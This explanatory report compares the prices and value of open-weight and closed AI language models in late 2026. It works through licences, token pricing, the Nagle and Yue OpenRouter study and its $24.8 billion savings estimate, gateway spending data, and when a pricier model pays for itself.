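# Are Open-Weight AI Models Cheaper and Better for Consumers and Businesses?

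## What open-weight models are and how they are priced

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published for others to download and run. A closed model stays on the machines of its developer or a few chosen partners, and customers pay to send it requests. In 2026 both kinds compete for companies that build software on language models, programmers who write code with them, and people who ask them everyday questions. The most capable models are closed, but open ones usually cost less. The savings depend on what buyers use the models for and who supplies them.

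A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running huge quantities of text through the program and repeatedly adjusting the weights to predict the text better, then adjusting them further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Using the finished model is called inference. The model computes its reply to a request one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Training is a large cost that the developer pays once per model, while inference adds a cost for every request. Anyone who downloads published weights pays only for inference.

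Some open-weight models can be downloaded but are too large to run on an ordinary office computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top model of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is a 1.56-terabyte download.

### Open weights, open source and licences

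Open source AI requires more than open weights, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, explains the difference in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. To meet its definition of open source AI, a developer must also share the code and information about the training data, so that others can study and rebuild the model as well as run it. Hardly any commercial developer does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the maker of the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the required information about the data. The standard can be met, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. The missing data matters to buyers who want to audit a model, but those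 who only want cheap inference need just the weights and a suitable licence.

Licences vary a good deal. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released its V4.1 Flash model under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, modify and sell the software. Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a post on the Kimi K3 release, that the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. This condition covers the companies best placed to undercut Moonshot, but not firms that run K3 for their own staff.

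Each licence covers one release, so a supplier's reputation for openness says little about the terms of a particular model. The Open Source Initiative reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence it has approved. A model can also go on sale before its weights are published. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October 2026 but published the weights only in early November, so the model was closed in practice for its first days on the market.

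### Four ways to buy

Most business customers pay by the token to use a closed model through its developer's API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. Anthropic sells its top model through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Nobody else can offer the model without the developer's consent, so the developer can charge what customers will pay for its abilities, and it has training costs to recover. It can also vary the price by speed and location. Anthropic doubles the price for faster service and adds 10% to keep processing inside the United States. OpenAI takes 30% off for eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off for those that can wait up to eight.

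Developers of open-weight models also run APIs and bill in the same way, but other companies may be able to sell the identical model, which limits how far the developer can raise its price. DeepSeek also charges twice as much at peak times. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the peak as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which corresponds to Beijing office hours with a lunch break. An American company working normal hours therefore pays the lower rate all day.

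An independent host takes published weights, runs them on its own or rented machines and sells access. It has no training costs to recover, so its price only has to cover hardware, power, staff and a margin, which competition with other hosts pushes down. The result can be a much lower price than the developer's. Doubleword, for example, hosts an older DeepSeek model, V4-Flash-0731, for $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. DeepSeek itself charged $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak before it retired the model in September. This comparison slightly overstates Doubleword's price advantage, because Doubleword mainly sells delayed processing, has limited capacity for immediate replies, and charges more than DeepSeek did for cached text ($0.02 against $0.007).

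The discount disappears with Kimi K3, so open weights do not guarantee price competition. Doubleword charges $3 and $15 for immediate replies, the same as Moonshot. Willison found that most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many models through one connection, also charged that price when the weights came out. The licence may explain this, since a large host has to negotiate with Moonshot first. The model's size may also explain it, since few companies can run such a large model cheaply.

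The last option is self-hosting, in which the buyer runs the model on machines it owns or rents. The buyer pays for the machines, electricity and engineers whether or not any requests arrive, and no one quotes a price per token. The cost per token is the total bill divided by the tokens processed, so it rises sharply when the machines are underused. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to models, says the practical minimum for running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

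Individuals mostly meet none of these prices. They use free apps or pay a flat monthly subscription, and the provider absorbs the token costs.

### From token prices to a bill

Price lists usually give three main prices for each model, all per million tokens. The input price covers what the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The output price covers what the model generates. For most current models it is four or five times higher than the input price, because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time. Many models also generate a chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and Google Cloud, for example, bills that reasoning at the output rate. Two models with the same list prices can therefore cost very different amounts on the same question if one generates more reasoning.

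The third number, the cached-input price, has become important with the spread of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps by calling tools. At every step, an agent sends the model its whole history again. The provider can cache its earlier computation and reuse it, which costs far less than processing the text again. Among the models in the table below, cached input costs between 2% and 10% of the normal input price. Franzen (2026) points out that an agent working on one body of code may reread far more old text than it reads new. DeepSeek (2026) likewise reports that cached input often makes up a large part of what agents cost. Some providers also charge for putting text into the cache. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep text for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours, compared with $8 for ordinary input.

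To compare models on one figure, analysts compute a blended price. They choose a mix of tokens, multiply each price by its share of the mix, and add up:

blended price = (fresh share × input price) + (cached share × cached price) + (output share × output price)

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. If a customer sends three fresh input tokens for each output token, the blended price is 0.75 × $8 + 0.25 × $40, or $16 per million. If an agent's traffic is 90% cached input, 8% fresh input and 2% output, the blended price is $0.18 + $0.64 + $0.80, or $1.62. That is about a tenth as much per token, only because the mix changed, so a blended price means very little unless the mix is quoted with it.

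### Suppliers and prices in December 2026

Most of the main open-weight suppliers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hy) and MiniMax. The others are Mistral in France and, in the United States, Nvidia (Nemotron) and Amazon, whose Ergo model appeared at the start of December. All but Mistral appear in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, among either the ten most used models or the fastest risers. The main closed suppliers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

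The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens for cheap and top models of both kinds. It includes the two blends worked out above, but no charge for writing to the cache. The DeepSeek row shows off-peak rates, which DeepSeek kept when it updated the model in October, according to Yotta Labs. Kimi's input and output prices come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and its cached price comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) on TrustList, a software directory. The other prices come from the sellers, including OpenAI's for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

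| Model | Weights | Input | Cached input | Output | Blend, 3 input to 1 output | Blend, agent mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Public, MIT licence | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.027 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Private | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | Private | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Public since November | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 0.54 |
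| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Private | 3.00 | 0.15 | 15.00 | 6.00 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Private | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 16.00 | 1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Private | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 16.00 | 1.62 |

The most expensive closed models cost about sixty times as much as the cheapest open one on both the simple blend and the agent mix. But some closed models are cheaper than open ones. GPT-6 Luna, which is closed, costs less than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for both input and output. DeepSeek matches Luna's price only when most of the traffic is cached, and at its peak rates it costs more on both mixes. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much as Fable 5.2 on the simple blend but a third as much on the agent mix, because cached input costs the same for both models. OpenAI's middle model, GPT-6.2 Sol, has the same input and output prices as Kimi, $2 and $10, but charges half as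 much for cached input. Buyers who compare open and closed models as if each group had a single price will therefore get the wrong answer for many jobs. These prices also don't account for differences in ability, including whether a cheaper model can do the task.

List prices also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek raised its prices sharply in August 2026, then cut them in September. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the cuts were as much as 32%. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a price a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's. On Google Cloud, the price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled to $4 and $20 when a promotion ended on 1 December.

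### Token share and spend share

Because open models are cheaper, their share of the market depends on whether it is measured in tokens or in spending. Token share is the part of all tokens that open models process, and spend share is the part of all spending on models that goes to them. Suppose open models process half of all tokens, at one seventh of the closed price. Buyers then spend $1 on open models for every $7 they spend on closed ones, so open models have 50% of the tokens and 12.5% of the spending. In general, if open models process a share *t* of tokens at a fraction *p* of the closed price, their spend share is *tp* / (*tp* + 1 − *t*).

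The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla, reports that open models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. If both figures describe the same traffic, they imply that tokens from open models on average sold for about a sixth of the price of tokens from closed models.

Token share overstates the commercial weight of open models, since people use more tokens when they are cheap. A free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, was one of the ten most used entries on OpenRouter in early December, which added to open models' token share but not to their spend share. Spend share doesn't show how much buyers save. If a company moves half its tokens from closed models to open ones at a seventh of the price, its bill falls by 43%, but the open supplier receives only an eighth of what the company still spends.

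### Three positions

Buyers and analysts disagree about how to respond to these prices. Some think most customers overpay. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that companies using frontier models for ordinary agent work are "chartering a jet to cross the street". Others think closed models are worth the higher price, because stronger models get hard work right more often and come with support and security that buyers would otherwise have to build. A third group uses both and picks a model for each task, as Gillin says many large companies do. Much of the disagreement is about things that can be measured: how far open models trail and on which kinds of work, what a finished task costs once long outputs, retries and checking are included, what it takes to run a model oneself, and whether any of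 the savings reach individual users. The rest is about the market. It is unclear whether open models have taken work from closed ones or grown alongside them, whether they have lowered closed-model prices, and whether developers who collect so little of the money can keep releasing models this cheaply.

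## The view that buyers overpay for closed models

People who think buyers overpay say that open models do most work nearly as well as closed ones for much less money, and that many buyers stay with closed models out of habit. They don't usually claim that open models are the best available. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech make the fullest case for this view. Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software and has used the pair's results to promote open models. Mozilla adds an argument about control, urging businesses in the presentation of its report on open source AI to "be owners, not renters" of the systems they depend on. Both organisations have a stake in open software, so their numbers need checking. Nagle and Yue publish enough of their working for others to check their results.

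### Competition between hosts

The argument starts from how many companies may sell each model. In 2025 only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft could sell GPT-5, whereas 16 hosts on OpenRouter sold DeepSeek-V3, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). If one of those hosts charges well above what its machines, power and staff cost, a rival can offer the identical model for a little less, and customers on a gateway like OpenRouter can switch with almost no effort. Repeated undercutting pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. That cost excludes training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model and which the developer still has to pay for.

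Extra sellers don't have this effect on a closed model. Five outlets belonging to Anthropic, Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

Prices in September 2025 partly support the argument. Nearly all open models on OpenRouter cost less than $1 per million input tokens and many cost less than $0.10, while many closed models cost more than $10 and OpenAI's o1-pro cost $150. Open models with more hosts also tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation. Even that weak correlation may have other causes, since small models are both cheap to run and easy to host. Nagle and Yue also plotted the lowest price for each model, and the lowest of 15 quotes will tend to be lower than the lowest of two.

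Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most serving open models. They found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, so weaker performance doesn't fully explain their lower prices.

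The results also suggest that competition between hosts has limits. When a host changed its price for a model, the number of tokens it processed changed by only a slightly larger percentage than the price did. If customers regarded hosts as interchangeable, a small price cut would win far more business. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and the length of text they accept, so a host can probably keep some margin, at least in the short run.

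### What the OpenRouter records show

Nagle and Yue collected daily figures from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. For each model, they recorded the input and output tokens it processed, the hosts that offered it and their prices. OpenRouter suits the question because its customers use both open and closed models. It also has good reason to keep prices current, because it passes on the hosts' prices and earns a 5.5% fee on the credits it sells.

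The records don't include customers' actual bills, so Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by list prices. Where several hosts sold the same model, they used the cheapest host's price. Their method has no separate price for cached input, so it probably overstates what customers spent on agents that reread long histories.

By this measure, open models processed 20.67% of tokens on average and received 4.18% of revenue, leaving closed models with about 80% and 96%. The 20% and 4% that the Open Source Initiative quotes from Mozilla almost certainly come from these figures. One company accounts for much of the revenue gap. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, out of about $4.2 million for all closed models from the ten largest developers. DeepSeek, the highest-earning open supplier, brought in $76,000.

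To compare ability, Nagle and Yue matched the models on OpenRouter to scores from two sources. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, provided results on GPQA (PhD-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (knowledge of 14 subjects) and LiveCodeBench (problems from programming contests). LM Arena provided ratings based on votes by users, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer.

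Weighted by use, open models scored 89.6% as high as closed ones on GPQA. In the first half of 2024, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score, and a year later they took 13. The common statement that open models catch up within three to six months comes from these figures.

If buyers cared only about price and test scores, open models should have had far more use than they did. Nagle and Yue estimated the shortfall with a regression on July 2025 data, which in simplified form is:

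log(tokens) = *a* × log(price) + *b* × (benchmark scores) + *c* × (open or closed)

*c* ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, depending on which benchmarks were included. Since *e*^−1.0 is 0.37 and *e*^−2.1 is 0.12, an open model received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than a closed model with the same price and scores. The paper presents this as a correlation and makes no causal claim. The result has the same direction but is no longer statistically significant when test scores can count differently for open and closed models.

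### How large the price gap is

Several figures for the price gap are in circulation. Nagle and Yue's all use input prices at the cheapest host and weight each model by the tokens it processed. From May to September 2025, the average price of open models was 15.66% of the average for closed models, or 84% lower, which means closed models cost about six times as much. For summer 2025 alone, the averages were $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed models, which makes open models about 87% cheaper and closed models about eight times as expensive.

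In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood correctly reports that open models cost 87% less than closed models, but then wrongly reverses the percentage, saying that closed models cost 87% more. A price 87% above the open-model price of $0.23 would be $0.43. The actual closed-model price is $1.86, about 700% more.

The discount was much smaller at the top of the market in 2026. In its September edition, Mozilla reported that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The open model cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower.

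| Comparison | Open price as a share of closed | Closed price as a multiple of open |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by use, May to September 2025 | 16% | 6.4 |
| Average weighted by use, summer 2025 | 12% | 8.1 |
| Models of equal measured intelligence, 2025 | about 10% | about 10 |
| Best open model against Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Best open model against the closed leader, September 2026 | 60% | 1.7 |

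The 2025 averages include many small, cheap models, while the 2026 rows each compare two expensive models. A buyer who needs a top model therefore shouldn't expect to pay a sixth of the closed price. All these figures are prices per token, not per finished task.

### Dominated models and the simulated switch

Nagle and Yue call a closed model dominated if an open model available in the same week scores higher on a benchmark and costs less. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million input tokens. Alibaba's open Qwen3 235B cost $0.18 and beat it on GPQA (0.75 against 0.67) and LiveCodeBench (0.52 against 0.46). Yet GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more.

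They then simulated what would happen if everyone using a dominated model switched to an open model that beat it, moving all of the dominated model's tokens in each of 14 weeks from June to August 2025. If several open models qualified, they tried three rules for choosing between them: the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of score to price. Closed models without a better and cheaper open rival kept their traffic. They ran each rule on each of four benchmarks (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and LM Arena), for a total of twelve runs.

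On average, 92% of the closed models were dominated, and they accounted for 79% of closed-model tokens. The switch cut the average price by 71%, from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens, and raised the average benchmark score by 14%. The price reduction ranged from 57% to 85% across the twelve runs. If the benchmarks reflect usefulness reasonably well, most buyers of closed models on OpenRouter could have used a better model for less than a third of the price.

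That is a big condition, and the simulation's design makes it easy for a closed model to count as dominated. Each run uses a single benchmark, so one open model may beat a closed model at science while a different one beats it at programming. A replacement never has to be better on all four benchmarks. The benchmarks also leave out much paid work. LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems, and Nagle and Yue note that it differs from tests that have a model fix real software projects.

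Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 are among the heavily used models that the study classes as dominated, and Anthropic took more than half of the closed revenue in the September week described above. But Demirer and colleagues found that when a new Sonnet model came out, it took use mainly from older Sonnet models and little from other developers' models. Anthropic's buyers apparently didn't see the alternatives as close substitutes. They may have been wrong, but they were using the models every day, and their judgement deserves some weight against a GPQA score. If they were right, much of the simulated saving disappears.

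The case is stronger for less demanding work. Demirer and colleagues found that people used models well below the frontier for most translation and role-play. They conclude that for many uses, the extra intelligence of frontier models doesn't seem to justify the price. But this usage also shows that many buyers were already choosing cheaper models where those were good enough.

### From OpenRouter to $24.8 billion

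Nagle and Yue reached their headline figure of $24.8 billion a year in missed savings by applying the OpenRouter result to the whole market. They estimate that OpenRouter's customers spent $49 million in the 14 weeks, or $182 million at an annual rate. They applied three savings rates from the simulation (57.4%, 70.6% and 80.0%) to that annual spending, which gives savings of $104 million to $146 million a year on OpenRouter alone.

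They estimated the size of the world market for 2025 in three ways. The first starts from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' survey of business spending. The second scales up from Google's published token volumes, and the third from an estimate of OpenAI's API revenue, using each company's share of activity on OpenRouter. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| Basis for the market estimate | Market in 2025 | Saving at 57.4% | Saving at 70.6% | Saving at 80.0% |
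|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures survey | 35.1 | 20.1 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| Google token volumes | 42.7 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 34.2 |
| OpenAI API revenue | 60.4 | 34.7 | 42.6 | 48.3 |

Nagle and Yue prefer the Menlo figure because it comes from a survey of actual spending on model APIs. But Menlo didn't report $35.1 billion. It reported $3.5 billion for 2024 and $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025. Nagle and Yue took the second figure as the total for six months and fitted an exponential curve to the two:

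spending rate = 0.896 × *e*^(2.304*t*), in billions of dollars a year, with *t* in years from the start of 2024

On this curve, spending grows tenfold every year. Buyers would have spent $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025, three quarters of the year's total, and by December they would have been spending at a rate of about $90 billion a year. The paper's appendix also includes estimates based on slower growth. A straight line gives a market of $21.2 billion, and a power curve gives $24.9 billion. At the middle savings rate, missed savings would be $15.0 billion and $17.6 billion, both below the published range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

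The $8.4 billion may not be a six-month total. The subheading of Menlo Ventures' press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), suggests that it is, because it compares the first six months of 2025 with all of 2024. But the first paragraph describes spending as "rising from $3.5 billion in late 2024, to $8.4 billion", which sounds more like an annual rate at two points in time. Demirer and colleagues describe the figures in a similar way. If they are annual rates and spending grew exponentially through both points, the 2025 market would be only about $9.5 billion, and the saving about $6.7 billion.

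A later figure from the same firm also suggests that $35.1 billion is too high. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* estimates that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including applications, training and infrastructure as well as models. If businesses had spent $35.1 billion on model APIs alone, less than $2 billion would have been left for everything else. The two figures differ somewhat in scope, since Menlo Ventures (2025) left out inference and model serving by clouds and hosts such as Azure and Fireworks, but APIs still seem unlikely to have made up so much of the total.

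The study presents its market sizes as order-of-magnitude estimates, which is fair. The $24.8 billion figure has since appeared in many places without that warning. According to *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026), Mozilla's July 2026 report repeats both that figure and the "six times" figure. These repetitions all come from the one study, so they add no independent support.

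The other large assumption is that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter, which carried between 0.3% and 1.1% of it, depending on the measure. Nagle and Yue reply that any bias makes their estimate too low. People who sign up for a gateway want to try different models, so if even they neglect open ones, other buyers probably neglect them more. That argument is reasonable for usage but less convincing for spending, because large companies often buy directly from closed developers and may not pay list price. The study also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, and some of those companies may already have made the savings.

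The estimate excludes chatbot subscriptions, so none of the $24.8 billion would go to people who pay a monthly fee for an app. Nagle and Yue also leave out image and video models and models that customers have fine-tuned. Leaving out fine-tuned models may understate the benefits of open models. Nagle and Yue think the value of open models as a base for fine-tuning and a source of knowledge for other developers could be larger than the savings they measured.

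### How much of the saving needs open models

Nagle and Yue also modeled the reverse switch, in which open models didn't exist and each open model's users moved to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. The extra cost would have been only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year when scaled up to the whole market.

Part of the reason is that open models had a small share of use to begin with. The other part is that many open models had closed alternatives, such as Google's Gemini Flash-Lite series, that cost far less than the popular closed models. This complicates the view that buyers should move to open models. Nagle and Yue accept that buyers could therefore avoid some of the waste identified in their study by moving from one closed model to a newer, better and cheaper one.

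The $24.8 billion thus combines the savings from leaving an expensive or outdated model with any further savings from choosing an open one. The simulation can't separate the two because it offered only open replacements. A fairer test of openness would give each buyer the cheapest adequate model, open or closed, and then measure how much the bill rises when open models are removed. The reverse switch does this only for people who were already using open models. With closed models as cheap as GPT-6 Luna on sale, buyers in December 2026 can still lower their bills by switching to either a cheaper closed model or an open one.

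Cheap closed models might not exist without pressure from open ones. Wladawsky-Berger, who writes a blog on technology and business, quotes Nagle describing open models as a "competitive floor" that keeps prices down. If so, the reverse switch understates the value of open models, because it assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors. The paper treats this pressure as likely but doesn't measure it.

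### Why buyers might stay with closed models

Nagle and Yue treat the missed saving as a measure of how much buyers value things the data doesn't show, and list what those things might be. They don't say that people who use dominated models are irrational.

Some of the reasons for choosing closed models are ones a well-informed buyer could have. Closed models may be safer, make fewer things up or write in a better style, and benchmarks don't fully capture these qualities. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts and software to one model. An established supplier can be held to a contract if something goes wrong, while a small host may offer little protection. Some buyers worry that a foreign-trained model or an unfamiliar host could leak their data. Others deliberately keep several suppliers, or use open models only for development and fine-tuning.

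The rest are failures of information. Buyers may not know that a better and cheaper model has come out, or may choose a well-known brand because nobody will blame them for it. Nagle and Yue have also met organisations that believe using an open model exposes their data to competitors. Others fear that foreign agents could intercept their requests to a Chinese-trained model even when they run it on their own machines.

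To the extent that the first group of reasons explains the $24.8 billion, buyers are knowingly paying for something they want, and the rest is waste that better information could prevent. The study can't show how the total divides between the two, but some publicity for it calls the whole sum waste, as in the title of TFiR's interview with Nagle, *Why Enterprises Waste $25B on AI Models*. Nagle told Eastwood that the estimate leaves out switching costs, which vary greatly between users and can make a move expensive at first even if it saves money later.

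In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge of open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough, which supports Nagle and Yue's claim that ability isn't the main thing holding buyers back. But maintenance and deployment cost money, and a price per token doesn't include the buyer's share of that work. Paying a host removes much of it, so these complaints apply most to self-hosting.

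Companies that use open models report good results, though the evidence is thin. ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* cites research by IBM and Morning Consult in which 51% of firms using open source AI tools saw a positive return, compared with 41% of other firms. IBM has an interest in this result because it publishes its own open models. Firms that choose open tools may also have more skilled engineers, which could explain the difference.

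Buyers on OpenRouter have also moved towards open models since the study. By June 2026 open models had 69.1% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify as open or closed, compared with about a fifth in Nagle and Yue's data. Whatever kept these users away in 2025 was evidently temporary. In Eastwood's article, Nagle advises companies to review their choice of model regularly, as they would any other software, and to pick one that suits the work rather than the best-known one.

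## The view that closed models are worth their higher price

Many companies that could move to a cheaper open model within minutes still pay for a closed one. People who think closed models are worth the higher price treat this as their best evidence. A company that runs a model all day learns how often it fails, how much correction its output needs and what customers complain about, and benchmarks measure little of this. If the company keeps paying several times more, it is probably getting something for the money. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, which means inferring what a product is worth to people from what they choose to pay. On this view, much of Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion isn't a missed saving.

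The reasoning holds only if buyers can switch models and know the alternatives. A gateway comes closest to meeting those conditions because it offers open and closed models in one place.

### Anthropic's premium on Vercel

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps for developers, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code. Even so, Anthropic took 65.1% of spending on the gateway in July 2026 with 29.8% of the tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The average Anthropic token therefore cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other developers:

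(65.1 / 29.8) / (34.9 / 70.2) = 4.4

In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic took more than 80% of the money.

Vercel describes the premium as the gap between what cheap models can do and what Anthropic's customers need done. Vercel sells ease of switching, so it has a reason to insist that nothing locks its customers in, but they do switch often. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Claude Fable 5 returned in July after a three-week suspension over export controls, and its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before, so they weren't paying for it out of habit. But this also weakens the case for Anthropic's premium, because many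 of the earlier users had apparently found a substitute within three weeks.

The 4.4 figure doesn't measure the extra cost of comparable work, because the average for "all other developers" includes a lot of very cheap traffic that Anthropic doesn't compete for. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, costs just over two thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while DeepSeek V4 Flash costs a sixteenth of that average.

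Cheap traffic also explains most of the rise in Anthropic's premium from 3.4 in June. That month Anthropic had 61% of spending and 32% of tokens, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). In July the average price across the gateway fell by 13.6%, which Vercel attributes entirely to customers choosing cheaper models. Together these figures imply that the average price of an Anthropic token barely changed, while the average for everyone else fell by about a quarter. If a company moves its chat app from Google to DeepSeek, for example, Anthropic's measured premium rises even though Anthropic's customers pay no more than before.

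Vercel also values every request at list price, so if Anthropic gives large customers bigger discounts than its rivals do, the true premium is smaller. Even with these caveats, customers sent Anthropic a large amount of work at high prices when they could have switched to much cheaper models by changing one line of code.

### What large companies say they are paying for

Vercel's records don't include buyers' reasons. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI and other AI companies, asked large companies about theirs. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the answers of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Each company had at least $500 million in annual revenue. More than a third preferred closed models, and that preference had grown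 steadily since the firm's first survey in March 2024.

The executives gave three main reasons: how fast closed models were improving, their companies' shortage of AI staff, and data security. The last surprised Wang and colleagues, since supporters of open models usually cite security as a reason to use them. A company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. But a company without the staff to do that safely may trust a large supplier's security more than its own.

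The executives also said that open and closed models were converging in total cost of ownership, which includes staff and machines as well as the model. Wang and colleagues write that where closed models still cost more in total, the gap in ability justified the difference. That judgement comes from people who had already chosen a supplier and had reason to defend the choice, but their purchases give it some support, at least for Anthropic. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, and far fewer used its older, cheaper models, so they seem to have wanted the strongest models available.

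The survey is weaker evidence than Vercel's records. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and stands to gain if large companies keep buying from it. The firm discloses the investment and says the sample wasn't random. "More than a third" is also a minority, so the result doesn't show that large companies as a group have rejected open models. The answers date from before January 2026, months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

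### When a more expensive model pays for itself

The most careful version of the argument counts the cost of mistakes. The expected cost of a task is the price of running the model plus the chance of failure times what a failure costs the business:

expected cost = price + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

Writing this out for two models and rearranging shows that the more expensive one is cheaper overall when

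(difference in success rate) × (cost of a failure) > (difference in price)

Suppose a closed model costs $1.00 a task and succeeds 95% of the time, while an open model costs $0.10 and succeeds 90% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, the closed model costs $900 more and fails 50 fewer times, so the buyer pays $18 for each failure avoided. If a failure costs more than $18, the closed model is the better buy even at ten times the price. A programmer whose time costs $90 an hour reaches $18 in twelve minutes, and many bugs take longer than that to find.

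The break-even cost of a failure depends heavily on the gap between the two models' success rates, which buyers seldom know precisely. If the closed model succeeds one percentage point more often, a failure has to cost more than $90 to justify the premium. If the gap is ten points, that threshold falls to $9. If both models succeed equally often, no cost of failure can justify the premium.

The formula uses the difference between the prices, not their ratio. If the closed model costs $0.10 a task and the open one $0.01, the closed model is still ten times as expensive, but with the same success rates as before, it pays for itself once a failure costs more than $1.80. A large gap in price per token may therefore hardly matter to a business that pays people to fix the mistakes.

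December 2026 prices give a similar result to the first example. A task that takes a million tokens in the agent mix described earlier costs $1.62 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.54 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Fable succeeded five percentage points more often, it would be cheaper overall once a failure cost more than $21.60. This assumes both models need the same number of tokens, which they may not.

The cost of a failure depends largely on when someone notices it. If an automatic test catches faulty code at once, the failure costs little more than another attempt, and the cheap model is usually the better value. A wrong figure on an invoice may require a refund and an hour of someone's time, and could lose the business a customer. By the formula, expensive models are therefore better suited to work in which mistakes are costly and hard to spot. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School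 of Economics, summarises a theoretical model with the same split, in which low-value users take the cheap open model and high-value users stay with the premium one.

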